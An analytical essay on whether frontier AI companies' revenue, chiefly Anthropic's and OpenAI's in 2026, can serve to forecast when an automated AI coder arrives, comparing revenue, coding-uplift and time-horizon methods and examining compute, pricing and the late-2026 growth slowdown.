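Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the project's forecasters expected growth to slow soon, and their median estimate of the current rate was five- to sevenfold a year. If revenue grows sixfold instead of tenfold in a year when ECI rises by 15 points, each point corresponds to less revenue growth, so reaching any revenue threshold takes more points.

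| Revenue threshold | Tenfold per 15 points | Sixfold per 15 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $200B | ECI 168, February 2027 | ECI 170, April 2027 |
| $1T | ECI 179, October 2027 | ECI 184, February 2028 |
| $5T | ECI 189, July 2028 | ECI 197, January 2029 |

Raising the threshold 25-fold delays the Automated Coder by less than two years in either column. The anchor is therefore much less sensitive to its most doubtful input than the time-horizon method was, but only on the assumption that revenue keeps growing very fast.

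### Capability in place of the calendar

If ECI rises by exactly 15 points every year, the revenue anchor gives the same date as a plain extrapolation over time. The two methods differ when the pace of progress changes. In the example with a $1 trillion threshold and tenfold growth, if slower data center construction halved the pace, the Automated Coder would arrive at the end of 2028 instead of October 2027. If AI sped up research enough to double the pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in March 2027.

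The full AI Futures Model forecasts such changes. It treats ECI as linear in the logarithm of effective compute, so each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points, and better software adds further points. The project admits that a single figure for training compute seems less and less adequate as a measure of what determines ability.

This improves on simply extrapolating revenue over time, because a skeptic who expects AI progress to stall can put the stall into the model and see how projected revenue changes.

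But the evidence for the link is weaker than the formula makes it look. ECI has risen by about 15 points a year and Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year, which gives a tenfold increase in revenue per 15 points. Anything else that grew steadily over the same years would fit ECI just as well, including the number of people who had heard of Claude. To test whether revenue follows capability, we need periods when capability growth sped up or slowed down, and there have been few.

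### Influences on revenue besides ability

The AI Futures Project lists two influences on revenue that it leaves out of its fit. One is the share of computing power that a company uses to serve customers. If a developer raises that share from 30% to 60% by moving chips away from training and experiments, and sells the extra capacity at the same price, its revenue doubles even though its models are no better.

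The other is the profit margin. A developer with little competition can charge far more than its costs, and a new rival can force it to cut prices while its models are improving. The project adds that even if both stayed constant, revenue might not be an exponential function of ECI.

The Automated Coder milestone adds a complication because it depends on a company's best internal model, which customers may not be able to buy. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before its release. If a company close to automating its own coding reserved its best models and more of its chips for research, its revenue growth could slow, and the revenue anchor would then give too late a date.

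One reader of the project's blog trusted the revenue anchor least of the three methods, because much of the year's AI revenue came from companies trying the technology out and from computing commitments that suppliers had financed. The point about trials is fair, but the one about financing applies more to the companies that sell computing power. Another reader objected that a developer can sell more AI without getting much closer to AI that works without human programmers.

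The forecasters try to adjust for all this by intuition when they choose their parameters. Their assumption of five- to sevenfold growth therefore has to account for both an expected slowdown and everything missing from the fit, and nobody outside the project can tell how much each of these lowered the figure.

The lower rate is still easy to defend, because part of Anthropic's tenfold growth came from gaining market share relative to OpenAI. Their combined revenue rose from $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $105 billion in August 2026, or roughly five and a half times a year, which is within the project's range.

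### Why coding uplift gets more weight

The AI Futures Project gives the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up AI developers' own software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast gives uplift a weight of 49.9%, according to a reader of the project's blog who quoted the forecast page. Revenue and time horizons share the rest.

The simplest version of the uplift method uses three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers twice as fast, that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain would have to rise from 1 to 19, which would take about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

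Forecasters disagree much less about the uplift that would signal an Automated Coder than about the revenue that would. The full model's median for this uplift is 32 instead of 20, which would delay the date by only three or four months. Uplift also measures programming ability more directly than revenue does, since a developer could earn more by selling Claude to law firms even if Claude got no better at programming.

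The weakness of Kokotajlo's calculation is that nobody knows the current uplift. METR's study found a speedup of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees gave an average estimate of 4 in an April survey. The calculation would give May 2029 if it started at 1.2 and September 2027 if it started at 4.

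The estimated rate of improvement is also weakly supported. It relies mainly on Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The 1.25 was a median among some of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the 4 was a geometric mean from a later survey, so part of the rise could come from asking different people and averaging their answers differently. The forecasters allowed for Mythos Preview being unusually strong, and Kokotajlo chose a slower rate than the surveys implied.

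Anthropic's accounts show fairly precisely what it earns, but the revenue that would accompany an Automated Coder is a guess. An error in that guess matters less when growth is fast, so revenue probably deserves somewhat more weight than the project's doubts about this threshold suggest. If growth slows, the case for giving it less weight is stronger.

### Three methods with similar answers

Uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. The project called this surprising and somewhat encouraging. Kokotajlo said he had only guessed the parameters, without first working out what dates they would produce, and that the agreement made him slightly more confident in the result.

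Agreement among the three methods should count for less than agreement between three separate teams, because the same people chose the parameters for all three. Someone who expects automated coding soon will tend to find both a lower revenue threshold and faster growth in uplift reasonable. The project's members acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, although Eli Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

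The methods also share most of their modeling, including the forecast of how fast effective compute will grow. If that forecast overestimates progress in chips or algorithms, the revenue and time-horizon methods will both give dates that are too early. The full uplift method relies on the same forecast, so agreement among the methods isn't evidence that the forecast is right.

The revenue anchor's agreement with the others is also not very surprising. If revenue grows sixfold a year, any threshold from $200 billion to $5 trillion gives a date between April 2027 and January 2029. A forecaster whose other methods pointed to late 2027 or 2028 would have had to choose a rather extreme threshold to get a clearly different date from revenue.

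The three forecasters differed far more from one another. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives these dates for the Automated Coder, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
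| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians are more than two years apart, although they used the same model and three methods. Some of the gap comes from adjustments they made after running the model, such as Lifland's for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Even so, a forecaster's judgment seems to affect the predicted date more than the choice between revenue and another measure does.

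### Revenue's part in the forecasts of 2026

The AI Futures Project's largest change before the autumn came in April, before the revenue anchor existed. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The project's main stated reasons all concerned time horizons. It cited revenue separately, as a sign that coding agents had become much more useful in practice, noting that Claude Code had reached a run rate of over $2.5 billion by early February, nine months after its release.

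In August, with the revenue and uplift anchors in place, both medians moved about half a year earlier. The project said that its timelines hadn't changed much and that it had mainly improved its evidence and modeling.

The far larger change in November followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and had little to do with revenue. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing. The team also read employee surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

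The estimate is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026) nevertheless concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had probably already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In its prospectus, Anthropic had said only that it might imminently meet that threshold.

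Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, the chance of an effect that large by November had been less than 4%. They now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. At that milestone, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This is a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder.

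None of the methods the forecasters list for the new forecast uses revenue. They extrapolated, among other things, the uplift employees reported, the share of research tasks Anthropic had automated, and AI's "research taste", meaning its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. They also went back to the AI Futures Model and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. Revenue could have influenced the forecast only indirectly, through that model or the forecasters' general impressions.

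Revenue would have indicated the opposite. Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October. Growth of sixfold a year would have taken it to about $102 billion. If ECI had risen at double its usual pace and revenue had kept up, the run rate would have reached about $159 billion.

This counts somewhat against the idea that revenue follows ability, but three months is a short period over which to test it. METR studied unreleased models, which earn nothing from customers, and progress on tasks with clear right answers may not carry over to the messier work that firms pay for. Anthropic's revenue had also grown very fast in the first half of the year. Between the end of 2025 and the end of October, revenue grew ninefold, about twice as much as the sixfold rate would imply.

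Outsiders can at least check the revenue figures, whereas they have to rely on METR's reading of evidence that Anthropic won't publish. If research at Anthropic really is twice as fast, it should lead to much better products, and 2027 revenue will help show whether customers find them much more useful.

### Progress and diffusion

Revenue growth from better models can last as long as the models keep improving, while growth from diffusion usually slows within a few years. You and Bye leave open whether each new level of capability starts its own wave of adoption or the overall market for frontier AI will saturate. If each level starts a new wave, diffusion is partly a delayed effect of model improvements, and revenue remains a useful measure of capability.

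The revenue anchor does not separate diffusion from ability, so it treats all past growth as the result of greater ability. Suppose diffusion tripled revenue each year and better models accounted for the remaining factor of about 3.3. If diffusion stopped, 15 ECI points would raise revenue only 3.3-fold. Revenue would then take about 27 months to grow from $65 billion to $1 trillion, instead of 14, and an anchor fitted to the earlier growth would have given a date about a year too early.

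Revenue growth from diffusion can easily be mistaken for evidence of capability progress, as the spring of 2026 shows. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic's own version of ECI rose about 8 points between the release of Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5 and that of Mythos Preview on April 7. If revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points, 8 points would multiply it by 3.4. Anthropic's run rate grew by almost exactly that factor, from $14 billion on February 12 to $47 billion in May.

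However, the run rate had already passed $30 billion on April 6, the day before Mythos Preview came out, so more than half of the growth, in percentage terms, came from models that customers could already buy. The close match is partly a coincidence, and Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with the public index because they include internal benchmarks. The growth in those two months looks more like diffusion, although an earlier improvement in coding agents probably set it off.

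One way to separate diffusion from progress more reliably would be to track spending between model releases. If customers spend more every month on a model that hasn't changed, the increase is diffusion. If spending jumps when a better model replaces it, the jump is probably progress. The result would be less clear if customers delayed projects because they expected a new model, or if prices changed on the day of the release.

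Comparing earlier and later customers at the same point after signing up would be more informative. Suppose firms that signed up in early 2025 spent an average of $10,000 in their third month, and similar firms that signed up a year later spent $40,000 in theirs. Both groups had the same time to spread AI through their offices, so diffusion inside each firm couldn't explain the difference. Better models would be the most likely cause, though the later firms might also have learned how to use AI from the earlier ones. Anthropic's net revenue retention doesn't allow this comparison, because it follows the same customers over time.

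Knowing what kind of work customers pay for would also help. If a hospital that had used Claude only to write letters began paying for it to check insurance claims from start to finish, a job older models had failed at, the new spending would reflect progress. If the hospital just bought the letter-writing tool for more departments, its bill might rise by the same amount, but a forecaster would learn nothing new about what AI can do.

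## Whether revenue can keep compounding

Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that "we expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time," as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Nearly every company that has become large could have said the same. Forecasters disagree about how soon and how far AI revenue growth will fall.

### How fast large companies grow

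A much larger sample supports You and Bye's observation that technology companies with over $1 billion in sales very rarely double in a year. Morgan Stanley (2026) collected five-year growth rates from 1950 to 2024 for US public companies that started with sales of $2–5 billion in today's money. Across 18,897 observations, sales grew by an average of 7.0% a year, with a standard deviation of 10.6 percentage points. The bank compared this with a forecast that OpenAI's sales would grow from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029. That is growth of 108% a year, more than nine standard deviations above the average.

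That distance can't be converted into a probability, because growth rates don't follow a bell curve. It mainly shows that the sample contains almost no companies like OpenAI. OpenAI has also already achieved much of the required growth. If it books about $35 billion in 2026, it needs to grow 61% a year for three more years to reach $145 billion.

Small companies rarely sustain fast growth either. The Smart Investor, an investing website, cites a study of large global companies since 1950 in which only 18.1% of those that started with less than $325 million in sales grew by more than 20% a year for ten years. The study is Mauboussin's *The Base Rate Book* (2016), which also gives a formula for combining such records with what we know about a particular company:

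expected result = group average + *r* × (company's result − group average)

Here *r* measures how well one period's result predicts the next. If *r* is 1, the forecast depends only on the company's own record, and if it is 0, only on the group average. If a company grew 200% last year and its group averages 7%, we would expect it to grow about 104% next year with an *r* of 0.5, but only 26% with an *r* of 0.1. Nobody can measure *r* for frontier AI companies, because there are only two of them and they have only a few years of sales.

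Exponential View forecast OpenAI's revenue using a rule based on the investment firm ICONIQ's data on fast-growing software companies. Once such a company's annual revenue passes $50 million, its growth rate tends to fall by a third to a half each time its revenue doubles.

OpenAI and Anthropic have so far grown faster than this rule predicts. Their combined run rate grew 210% in 2024, passing $4 billion around the middle of the year, and then doubled three times to reach $30 billion at the start of 2026. Under the rule, their growth would have slowed to between 26% and 62% a year by then, but they grew 250% in the next seven months.

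Suppose their combined revenue of $130 billion is growing 200% a year and the rule starts to hold now, so that growth falls by a third to a half with each doubling of revenue. Revenue would then reach $2 trillion in four to six years and $10 trillion in ten to thirty years. If it kept tripling every year, it would reach $2 trillion in two and a half years and $10 trillion in four.

Critics of the claim that AI growth is unprecedented have offered three comparisons:

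- Zoom, the video-call company, doubled its revenue in a single quarter of 2020, from a run rate of over $1 billion. Its growth fell to single digits within about two years, as offices and schools reopened.
- Moderna more than doubled its revenue in one quarter of 2021, from a run rate of about $7 billion, by selling COVID vaccines. Its revenue fell by more than half in 2023, when far fewer people wanted another dose.
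- Nvidia has kept doubling every year since its run rate passed $100 billion, but its growth comes from AI too.

A defender of Larsen's argument replied that Zoom and Moderna needed a pandemic, while Anthropic grew faster from a larger base just by improving its product. That is a real difference, but a sudden improvement can work much like a shock to demand. When coding agents became reliable enough in late 2025, many programmers wanted them at once, and most of them could get one within months. Unlike demand for vaccines, this demand shouldn't go away afterward. The comparison therefore suggests that growth could stop quickly, but not that revenue would collapse.

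The fastest companies have also been getting faster. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, calculates that Microsoft took 28 years to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in revenue, Amazon 18, Google 14 and ByteDance 6. According to Epoch AI, as reported by The Decoder, only seven US companies in fifty years had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade. The quickest, Tesla and Meta, took seven years. Anthropic passed $10 billion in annual sales in 2026 and would pass $100 billion in 2027 if its sales that year averaged about a quarter above their October level.

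A record drawn mostly from slower eras may therefore understate what is possible now. But these lists cover only the most successful company of each period, and they show how fast it grew, not how long its best years lasted. Base rates give a good reason to expect a slowdown, but they have been a poor guide to its timing, since anyone who relied on them would have predicted one in 2024, 2025 and 2026.

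### How large the next wave has to be

ChatGPT and then coding agents each set off a surge in revenue, and You and Bye ask how many more such thresholds lie ahead. Whether revenue keeps compounding depends as much on the size of each surge as on the number.

If chatbots level off at $10 billion a year, coding agents at $100 billion and agents for other office work at $1 trillion, total revenue grows about tenfold with each new wave. If office agents instead level off at $100 billion, they bring in as much as coding agents but raise the total only from $110 billion to $210 billion. For growth to keep compounding, each wave has to be several times larger than all the earlier ones combined.

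Subscriptions for office workers are unlikely to be enough to keep revenue compounding. Deloitte, the consulting firm, has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, according to Sacra. At $20 a month, the starting price of a business seat, that would bring in $113 million a year, or about a seven-hundredth of Anthropic's run rate. Anthropic would need to sell nearly 340 million more seats at that price to double its revenue. For a new source of revenue to exceed coding, accountants and lawyers would have to hand long tasks to agents, as programmers do, and pay by usage.

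There are early signs of this. Sacra mentions that PwC, another consulting firm, reported cutting an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. Scientific research might be another large market, but Anthropic has disclosed no significant revenue from it.

Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, and thinks new models are key to starting growth. The figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because if every customer switched to the newest model on release and spent the same as before, new models would soon account for all of Anthropic's revenue without having caused any growth. The figure does show that customers switch to new models quickly, so a company that releases a disappointing model could lose a lot of business within months.

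### Revenue per unit of compute

AI companies can sell only as much as their chips can produce. We can write a developer's revenue as a product:

revenue = compute used for customers × revenue per unit of compute

Kokotajlo used this identity to question Larsen's assumption that Anthropic would keep growing tenfold a year. He expected the company's compute to roughly triple in 2027 and again in 2028. If the share used for customers stayed the same, revenue per unit of compute would have to rise about 3.3-fold (10 ÷ 3) each year. He thought Anthropic had grown largely by moving compute from research to customers, which it can't do forever because the share can't exceed 100%.

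Part of this can be checked because Anthropic's prospectus discloses what the company spends on compute and infrastructure, including compute for research. Dividing revenue by that spending gives a rough version of Kokotajlo's second factor. The figures come from Sacra, and those for the first quarter of 2026 are calculated from its totals.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
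| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January–September 2025 | $2.5B | $4.4B | $0.58 |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7B | $3.4B | $1.40 |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6B | $5.6B | $2.08 |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0B | $9.9B | $1.72 |

Anthropic's revenue grew thirteenfold between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. Its compute spending grew by a factor of 4.3, and its revenue per dollar of compute by a factor of 3. So Anthropic did roughly what Kokotajlo had thought would be hard. When somebody pointed out that the company's revenue had tripled in the first three months of 2026, he admitted he was surprised but stood by his reasoning.

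Moving compute from research to customers doesn't seem to explain most of the growth. Kahn reports that serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, up 135% on a year earlier, while revenue rose 1,300%. Each dollar spent on serving customers therefore brought in about $6.80, compared with a little over $1 a year before. (Kahn also gives $9.7 billion for research computing, which is more than Sacra's figures allow for all computing in those six months, so the split between the two uses is uncertain.)

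Revenue per dollar can rise even if companies don't charge more for the same product. Engineers can make a model run on fewer chips, and paying work can fill idle capacity. Customers can also choose more expensive models. Fable 5.1 costs two and a half times as much per token as Opus 5.5, and five times as much as Sonnet 5.5. Customers may be glad to pay more if the better model finishes a job that the cheaper one would have failed at.

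But revenue per dollar of compute seems unlikely to triple every year. If Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold and its compute spending tripled each year for two more years, the ratio would rise from $1.72 to about $19. Compute, including all research, would then cost only 5% of revenue, which would give rivals a strong incentive to undercut Anthropic's prices.

Anthropic is contracted to pay $69.8 billion for capacity in the twelve months after September 2026. At $1.72 to $2.08 of revenue per committed dollar, that capacity would support sales of $120–145 billion over the same period, which is consistent with revenue roughly tripling over the year. Tenfold growth would mean sales of about $280 billion, or $4 per committed dollar, almost twice the ratio Anthropic achieved in its best quarter.

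Anthropic could still buy more compute. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes an analyst who says a company short of compute can limit usage, delay new customers, or buy scarcer capacity elsewhere, possibly at a higher price. Anthropic bought extra capacity in the third quarter. *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but it needed more than it had planned for and spent $5 billion on short notice, half of its computing bill for the quarter.

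How much capacity Anthropic can rent may also depend on its competitors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply much of its compute and need chips for their own AI products, so Anthropic warned investors that they might put their own needs first. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes Anthropic's response, a program called Anthropic Direct. Through it, Anthropic will lease capacity in dedicated data centers that outside partners build and manage.

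### Prices and cheaper rivals

Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in the third quarter, but they lowered its average price by only a little over 3%, and growth in usage easily made up for that.

Larger price cuts would be harder to offset. If prices halve in a year, customers have to use six times as much AI for revenue to triple. If compute only triples over the same year, each task also has to use half as much compute. Both may be possible, but falling prices use up some of the efficiency gains that would otherwise raise revenue.

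We can't tell from the accounts how strongly customers respond to lower prices. Some of the extra usage in the third quarter presumably came from jobs that hadn't been worth doing at the old price, and revenue from those jobs offset part of the price cuts. Other customers would have bought just as much at the old price. Separating the two effects would require comparing similar customers who faced different prices.

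The pressure on prices comes partly from OpenAI, whose price cuts for developers Sacra describes as aggressive. In mid-August, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna, ranked third by tokens processed on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. OpenRouter warns that tokens don't translate directly into spending. A cheap model can process far more tokens for the same money.

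Open-weight models are a more basic threat. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, argues that free models that run on private servers, or even on a laptop, raise doubts about whether AI in its current form will ever be sustainably profitable. Anthropic's accounts are evidence against the stronger version of this argument, because the company earned $6.80 for each dollar it spent serving customers when they could already download good free models.

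Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a free model, but its 2.8 trillion parameters are far too many for an ordinary computer, so most companies that want it will pay somebody to host it. A host that spent nothing on developing the model can charge little more than the cost of its chips. This limits what a frontier developer can charge for any task that an open model does equally well. Anthropic can keep its high revenue per unit of compute only on work that open models can't yet do, and that work changes every few months.

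### Whose budgets the money comes from

The next table compares the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, about $130 billion, with the customer budgets that might fund it.

| Budget | Yearly size | $130B as a share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay of US software developers | About $250B | 52% |
| World spending on software | Over $1T | Under 13% |
| Pay of programmers worldwide | About $1.5T | 9% |
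| Pay for remote work worldwide | $20T | 0.7% |
| Pay for all knowledge work worldwide | $35T | 0.4% |

The first three figures are rough. The first is based on an assumed 1.8 million developers earning an average of $140,000, and the third on an assumed 30 million programmers earning an average of $50,000. The $20 trillion figure is Erdil's estimate, and the $35 trillion figure is the AI-generated estimate that a commenter used in the debate over Schubert's essay.

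AI revenue from coding could soon approach its limit. Suppose half of the $130 billion, or $65 billion, pays for coding, and AI companies can collect about a tenth of what programmers earn, the fraction Greenblatt assumed for remote work in general. Coding revenue could then reach $150 billion, 2.3 times its present level. If it tripled every year, it would reach that limit in about nine months. The limit would be higher if cheaper programming led companies to commission much more software.

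The limit also applies to a single employer. Spending $6,000 a year on AI for a programmer who costs $150,000 is a minor expense. If that spending tripled every year, it would reach $162,000 after three years, more than the programmer costs. The employer would pay that only if each programmer produced far more than before, or if it employed fewer of them.

Anthropic's large customers pay an average of $2.2 million a year, and existing customers recently paid about nine times as much as a year earlier. Two more years of that growth would bring the average to nearly $180 million. Few of these 11,900 customers could pay that from a software budget, so most of it would have to come from their wage budgets.

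Total pay for knowledge work is $20 trillion, which leaves room for many more years of growth. A tenth of that is about fifteen times what OpenAI and Anthropic earn now. But companies can't redirect wages as fast as they can change a software subscription. They first have to convince themselves that an AI can do the job, and then hire fewer people or let some go.

### Commitments made in advance

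Anthropic signs contracts for compute long before it knows what customers will buy, and those customers can mostly cut their spending at short notice. Williams (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that the company can easily pay for the compute it has ordered if revenue keeps growing exponentially, but may struggle to if demand for Claude Code and its other products is close to saturation.

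The commitments of $895 billion do not require extraordinary growth, because Anthropic can spread them over nearly two decades. Sacra reports that about $447.5 billion is due before 2031 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. Subtracting the $69.8 billion for the first twelve months leaves an average of about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. To keep earning $2 for each dollar of compute, Anthropic would need annual revenue of about $230 billion in the middle of that period. That is less than three times its October run rate and would take growth of about 50% a year.

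This is far slower than the growth that revenue-based forecasts of short timelines rely on. If Anthropic's revenue tripled every year, it would pass $1.3 trillion by the middle of 2029, and the company would need several times as much compute as it has ordered. Mowshowitz also expects it to need more compute. The compute commitments show that Anthropic is betting on substantial growth, but they aren't evidence that it expects its revenue to keep tripling.

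Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and charitable donations, fell from 19% to 15% in the third quarter. This was mostly because short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under long contracts, according to the filing quoted by Nolan. Adjusted profit still rose by about $300 million to $2.5 billion. Anthropic has $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, which gives it time to replace expensive capacity with cheaper capacity.

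OpenAI has less financial room. Landymore reports that it made an operating loss of $13.5 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter. Forlini reports that the company expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year and has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at that pace. It has also had trouble completing a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target valuation and the amount it wanted to raise.

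Neither company ran out of money in the autumn, so lack of cash can't explain the slowdown. Financing could still turn a brief slowdown into a long one. Investors who see flat sales may lend less or ask for better terms, and a company may then order fewer chips. Since capacity takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, smaller orders at the end of 2026 would limit what the company could sell in 2028, even if demand had recovered long before.

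### Why growth slowed in late 2026

The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at a pace of 7.5x a year until August, then 2–3x a year until the end of October. Plausible explanations for the slowdown are too little compute, competition, growing saturation of the coding market, and chance.

A shortage of compute explains Anthropic's third quarter fairly well. A company with weak demand would be unlikely to pay extra for $5 billion of computing at short notice, unless it wanted the chips for research. But the strength of this explanation depends on the premium Anthropic paid for short-term compute, which it has not disclosed. If it paid the usual price, its capacity grew 78% in the quarter while its revenue grew only 47%, and the problem was demand. If it paid twice the usual price, capacity grew only about 33%, and revenue per unit of compute rose. At a premium of roughly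 50%, capacity and revenue would have grown at the same rate, assuming Anthropic bought no short-term compute in the second quarter.

A chip shortage doesn't fit OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn, because a company short of chips would have had more willing buyers than it could serve. According to Landymore, insiders blamed customers who hadn't increased their spending and a poor reception for GPT-6.2. One early tester said publicly that he "genuinely hated" parts of the model, though he praised its ability to operate a computer.

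Competition better explains the timing at each company. Mowshowitz writes that users disliked several Claude models in a row, that customers had concerns about how Fable handles their data, and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50% in the third quarter, while Anthropic's run rate rose only about 9% in August and September. In October this reversed, as Anthropic added $10 billion and OpenAI added almost nothing. Customers would produce this pattern if they used both companies' models and moved work to whichever was better.

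Customers who switch from OpenAI to Anthropic don't change the two companies' combined revenue, whose growth slowed. Competition could explain the slowdown only if customers went to other developers or paid less for the same work. Anthropic's price cuts were too small to explain much of it. Forlini mentions well-received new models from Google and Amazon, but Google's came out in late November and Amazon's in December, too late to explain a slowdown that began in the summer. Earlier Google models or open-weight models may have taken some business.

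Both companies' growth would slow as the coding market became saturated, and Anthropic's run rate since February does look more like the middle of an S-curve than an exponential. It rose from $14 billion in mid-February to $81 billion at the end of October, an average of about $8 billion a month. A straight line between the two passes close to the run rates for early April and late September, although those for May and July lie well above it. If Anthropic kept adding $8 billion a month, its revenue would roughly double over the next year and grow by about half the year after.

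October's $10 billion increase shows that the market isn't saturated yet. It could still be approaching saturation, since revenue on an S-curve keeps rising for some time after its growth rate starts to fall. To tell whether it is, we would need to know how much customers spend on coding and how much on other work, which neither company publishes.

Chance could also explain a good deal. OpenAI's revenue rose 18% from the first quarter to the second, from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion, according to Sacra's *OpenAI*. It then rose by nearly half in the third. In April, Fortune (2026) described slowing user growth and missed revenue goals at the company, and Oracle's and SoftBank's shares fell on the news. The third-quarter increase showed that OpenAI's growth had not ended.

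Some people also claim that customers use less AI in the summer. That would fit Anthropic's growth, which was slow in August and September and faster in October, but OpenAI's growth followed the opposite pattern. Even without a seasonal effect, a quarter of unusually fast growth is usually followed by a slower one. Mauboussin illustrates this with the heights of fathers and sons. A man six inches taller than average tends to have a son only three inches taller than average. After Anthropic grew 144% in one quarter, we should have expected slower growth in the next.

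Scarce compute can't explain OpenAI's slower growth, and customers switching between the two leaders can't explain the slower total growth. The evidence doesn't show whether the coding market is filling up or just pausing after an unusual surge, because either would slow growth at both companies for a few months. Several of these causes probably acted together.

### What the coming quarters could show

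Anthropic's revenue growth will probably be lower in the fourth quarter than in the third, even if business has picked up. Its October run rate implies sales of about $6.75 billion that month. If sales stay at that level, revenue for the quarter will be about $20 billion, up 19%. If they keep growing by 14% a month, as the run rate did in October, it will be about $23 billion, up 37%. To match the third quarter's 47%, sales would have to grow by more than 20% in both November and December, a pace that would multiply them roughly tenfold in a year.

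Comparisons with the previous year will instead overstate recent growth. Anthropic booked $2 billion in revenue in the last quarter of 2025, so its revenue for the last quarter of 2026 will be about ten times higher even if sales haven't grown since October. The accounts for the first half of 2027 should be more useful, because new capacity will have opened by then and both companies will probably have released new models.

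| Main cause of the slowdown | Combined sales of the two companies | Prices and margins | Other signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scarce compute | Speed up as contracted capacity opens | Prices hold, and margins recover | Anthropic buys less short-term compute |
| Competition | Grow slowly, with gains going to whoever has the better model | Both fall | Google and open-weight models gain share |
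| A filling coding market | Grow slowly at both companies, even after popular releases | Prices fall if developers compete for the same customers | Existing customers stop increasing their spending |
| Chance | Return to faster growth within a quarter or two | Little change | OpenAI recovers without any major change in its products |

Revenue per dollar of compute would be especially informative. If it rises back above $2 while sales grow faster, a shortage of affordable compute was probably limiting Anthropic's sales. If Anthropic adds a lot of compute and the ratio keeps falling, it has more than customers want at current prices.

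Growth in other industries could hide a saturated coding market. If programmers' spending leveled off in 2027 just as law firms and insurers started handing whole jobs to agents, total revenue might keep tripling, and the accounts would not show that coding had slowed.

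## How many people and firms use AI, and how much

The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew about 4.3-fold in the first ten months of 2026. Over the same months, the share of US firms using AI in the Census Bureau's survey grew only 1.4-fold, from about 18% to 25%. Most of the revenue growth must therefore have come from customers spending more, rather than from new customers. Most published adoption figures measure breadth (how many people or firms use AI at all) rather than depth (how much they use it).

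### Consumers

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September. The company had hoped to reach 1 billion early in the year but didn't announce that it had until around the start of August, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). A monthly count is easier to raise than a weekly one, because someone who opens an app once a month is included in every monthly total but only about a quarter of the weekly ones.

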